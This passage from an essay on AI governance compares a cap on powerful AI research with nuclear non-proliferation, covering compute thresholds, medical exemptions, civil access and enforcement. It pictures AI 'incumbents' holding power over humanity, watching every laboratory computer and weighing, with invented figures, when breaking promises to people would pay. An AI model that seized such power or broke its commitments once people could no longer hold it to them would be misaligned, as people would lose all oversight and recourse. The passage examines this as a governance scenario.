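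People can therefore influence this restraint mainly before AIs become powerful. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), the company's founders said that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits for such systems, but admitted that they did not know how to design a way to do this. The effect of this difference is the hardest to predict, because it could raise *V*, the value an AI puts on people living freely, well above anything the nuclear powers felt for newcomers, or leave it at zero.

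### Could a cap on AI research spare medicine?

The nuclear cap leaves most science alone because few laboratories need plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says that AI has no equivalent of the sharp distinction between civil and military nuclear programmes. That distinction is less sharp than the Bulletin suggests, since the same enrichment plant can serve a reactor or a bomb, but inspectors can at least measure the enrichment level. A program that finds patterns in medical scans may use nearly the same methods as one that helps build a better AI.

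AI is also much more widespread than nuclear technology was. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* argues that aviation is the better model because AI is already part of daily life, whereas governments tightly controlled nuclear technology from the start. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) also prefers rules for particular sectors. This is good advice on everyday uses of AI, but it doesn't help with a cap on the most powerful systems, because aviation authorities try to make flying safe and have never tried to stop anyone from building a faster aircraft.

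Existing biology models show how hard it would be to draw the line. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took less than 10²² operations to train, so its developers would not have needed permission under the thresholds of Scher and colleagues. ESM3, a 2024 model that can design new proteins, took slightly more than 10²⁴, which is over the limit, so its developers would have needed one of the treaty's exceptions for safe, narrow applications. The draft treaty also limits medium-sized runs to an approved list of methods, which would slow down any scientist who needed a new one.

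Human inspectors count operations because they can't reliably tell in advance which model will be dangerous. AI inspectors that understood the subject much better might judge each project individually, stop the few that led towards a rival and let the rest of science continue. A large gap in ability therefore makes a narrow cap more feasible.

A wide gap gives the AIs little reason to keep a cap narrow, because people would bear the loss if the AIs banned too much. The nuclear suppliers were in a similar position, and they withheld enrichment technology from nearly everyone, including countries that had done nothing wrong. AIs that were unsure about a line of medical research might likewise find it simplest to forbid it. A narrow cap also requires close inspection, so people might keep their laboratories but have an AI watching every computer in them. A wide gap makes a narrow cap easier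 to run, but whether the AIs would choose one is much less certain and depends again on *V*.

### What civil access would mean

Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on the NPT's promise that every member should share in the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology. Under their treaty, members could keep using existing AI, while non-members could not own the chips needed to run large systems. Developing countries have heard similar promises elsewhere, as when Secretary-General António Guterres called for "locked-in access" for them at United Nations talks in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

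A country can rent AI that someone else runs, or it can keep its own copy. Renting AI, like running a power station on imported fuel, leaves a country vulnerable to a cutoff from abroad. In June 2026 the American Commerce Department banned foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and the company briefly had to disable them altogether, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). The government lifted the ban after Anthropic added cybersecurity safeguards. A reactor can usually run for a year or more on the fuel already inside it, but a customer who rents AI loses it the day access is cut off.

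A local copy of an AI model gives its holders more secure access than renting does, because no supplier can switch it off. But they can also retrain it out of inspectors' sight, which makes it comparable to a national enrichment plant. Any country that enforces a cap on AI will probably prefer to offer rented access.

AI incumbents might avoid this conflict by giving people results instead of tools. An AI could hand over a new antibiotic, a better battery or the design of a fusion reactor without teaching anyone how to build an AI. The closest nuclear equivalent is radiotherapy. The IAEA's head writes in Hindustan Times' *The UN should stop trying to be everything to everyone* that the agency now works with more than 100 countries to provide it. The nuclear powers kept that kind of promise fairly willingly because it carried little risk. AIs could be far more generous. This difference favours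 a mild cap, but only for AIs that want people to do well. People would also have to give up making some discoveries themselves, which many scientists would count as a serious loss.

Enforcing the promise would be much harder than in the nuclear case, where enforcement was already weak. When Washington stopped supplying India's Tarapur power station, France took over. Newcomers could also complain at review conferences, or refuse further limits until the nuclear powers disarmed. Humans under one AI incumbent would have no other supplier and no court that could make the AI obey.

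People could enforce an AI's promise themselves for as long as the AI needed them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI loses 1 unit a year by keeping its promise, and that people could respond to a breach by withholding work worth 10 units a year to it. If robots halve the value of that work every year, it falls to 1.25 units after three years and about 0.6 after four. From then on the AI gains by breaking its promise unless it has some other reason to keep it. A second AI that had guaranteed the agreement might provide that reason, if that AI cared what happened to people.

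People would therefore do best to ask for things that an AI could not easily take back. They could insist on keeping factories that make medicines without an AI's help, and copies of narrow medical and engineering software that could not easily become a rival. These would work like a stockpile of reactor fuel. They would protect the treatments people already had, but they could not compel an AI to keep supplying new cures.
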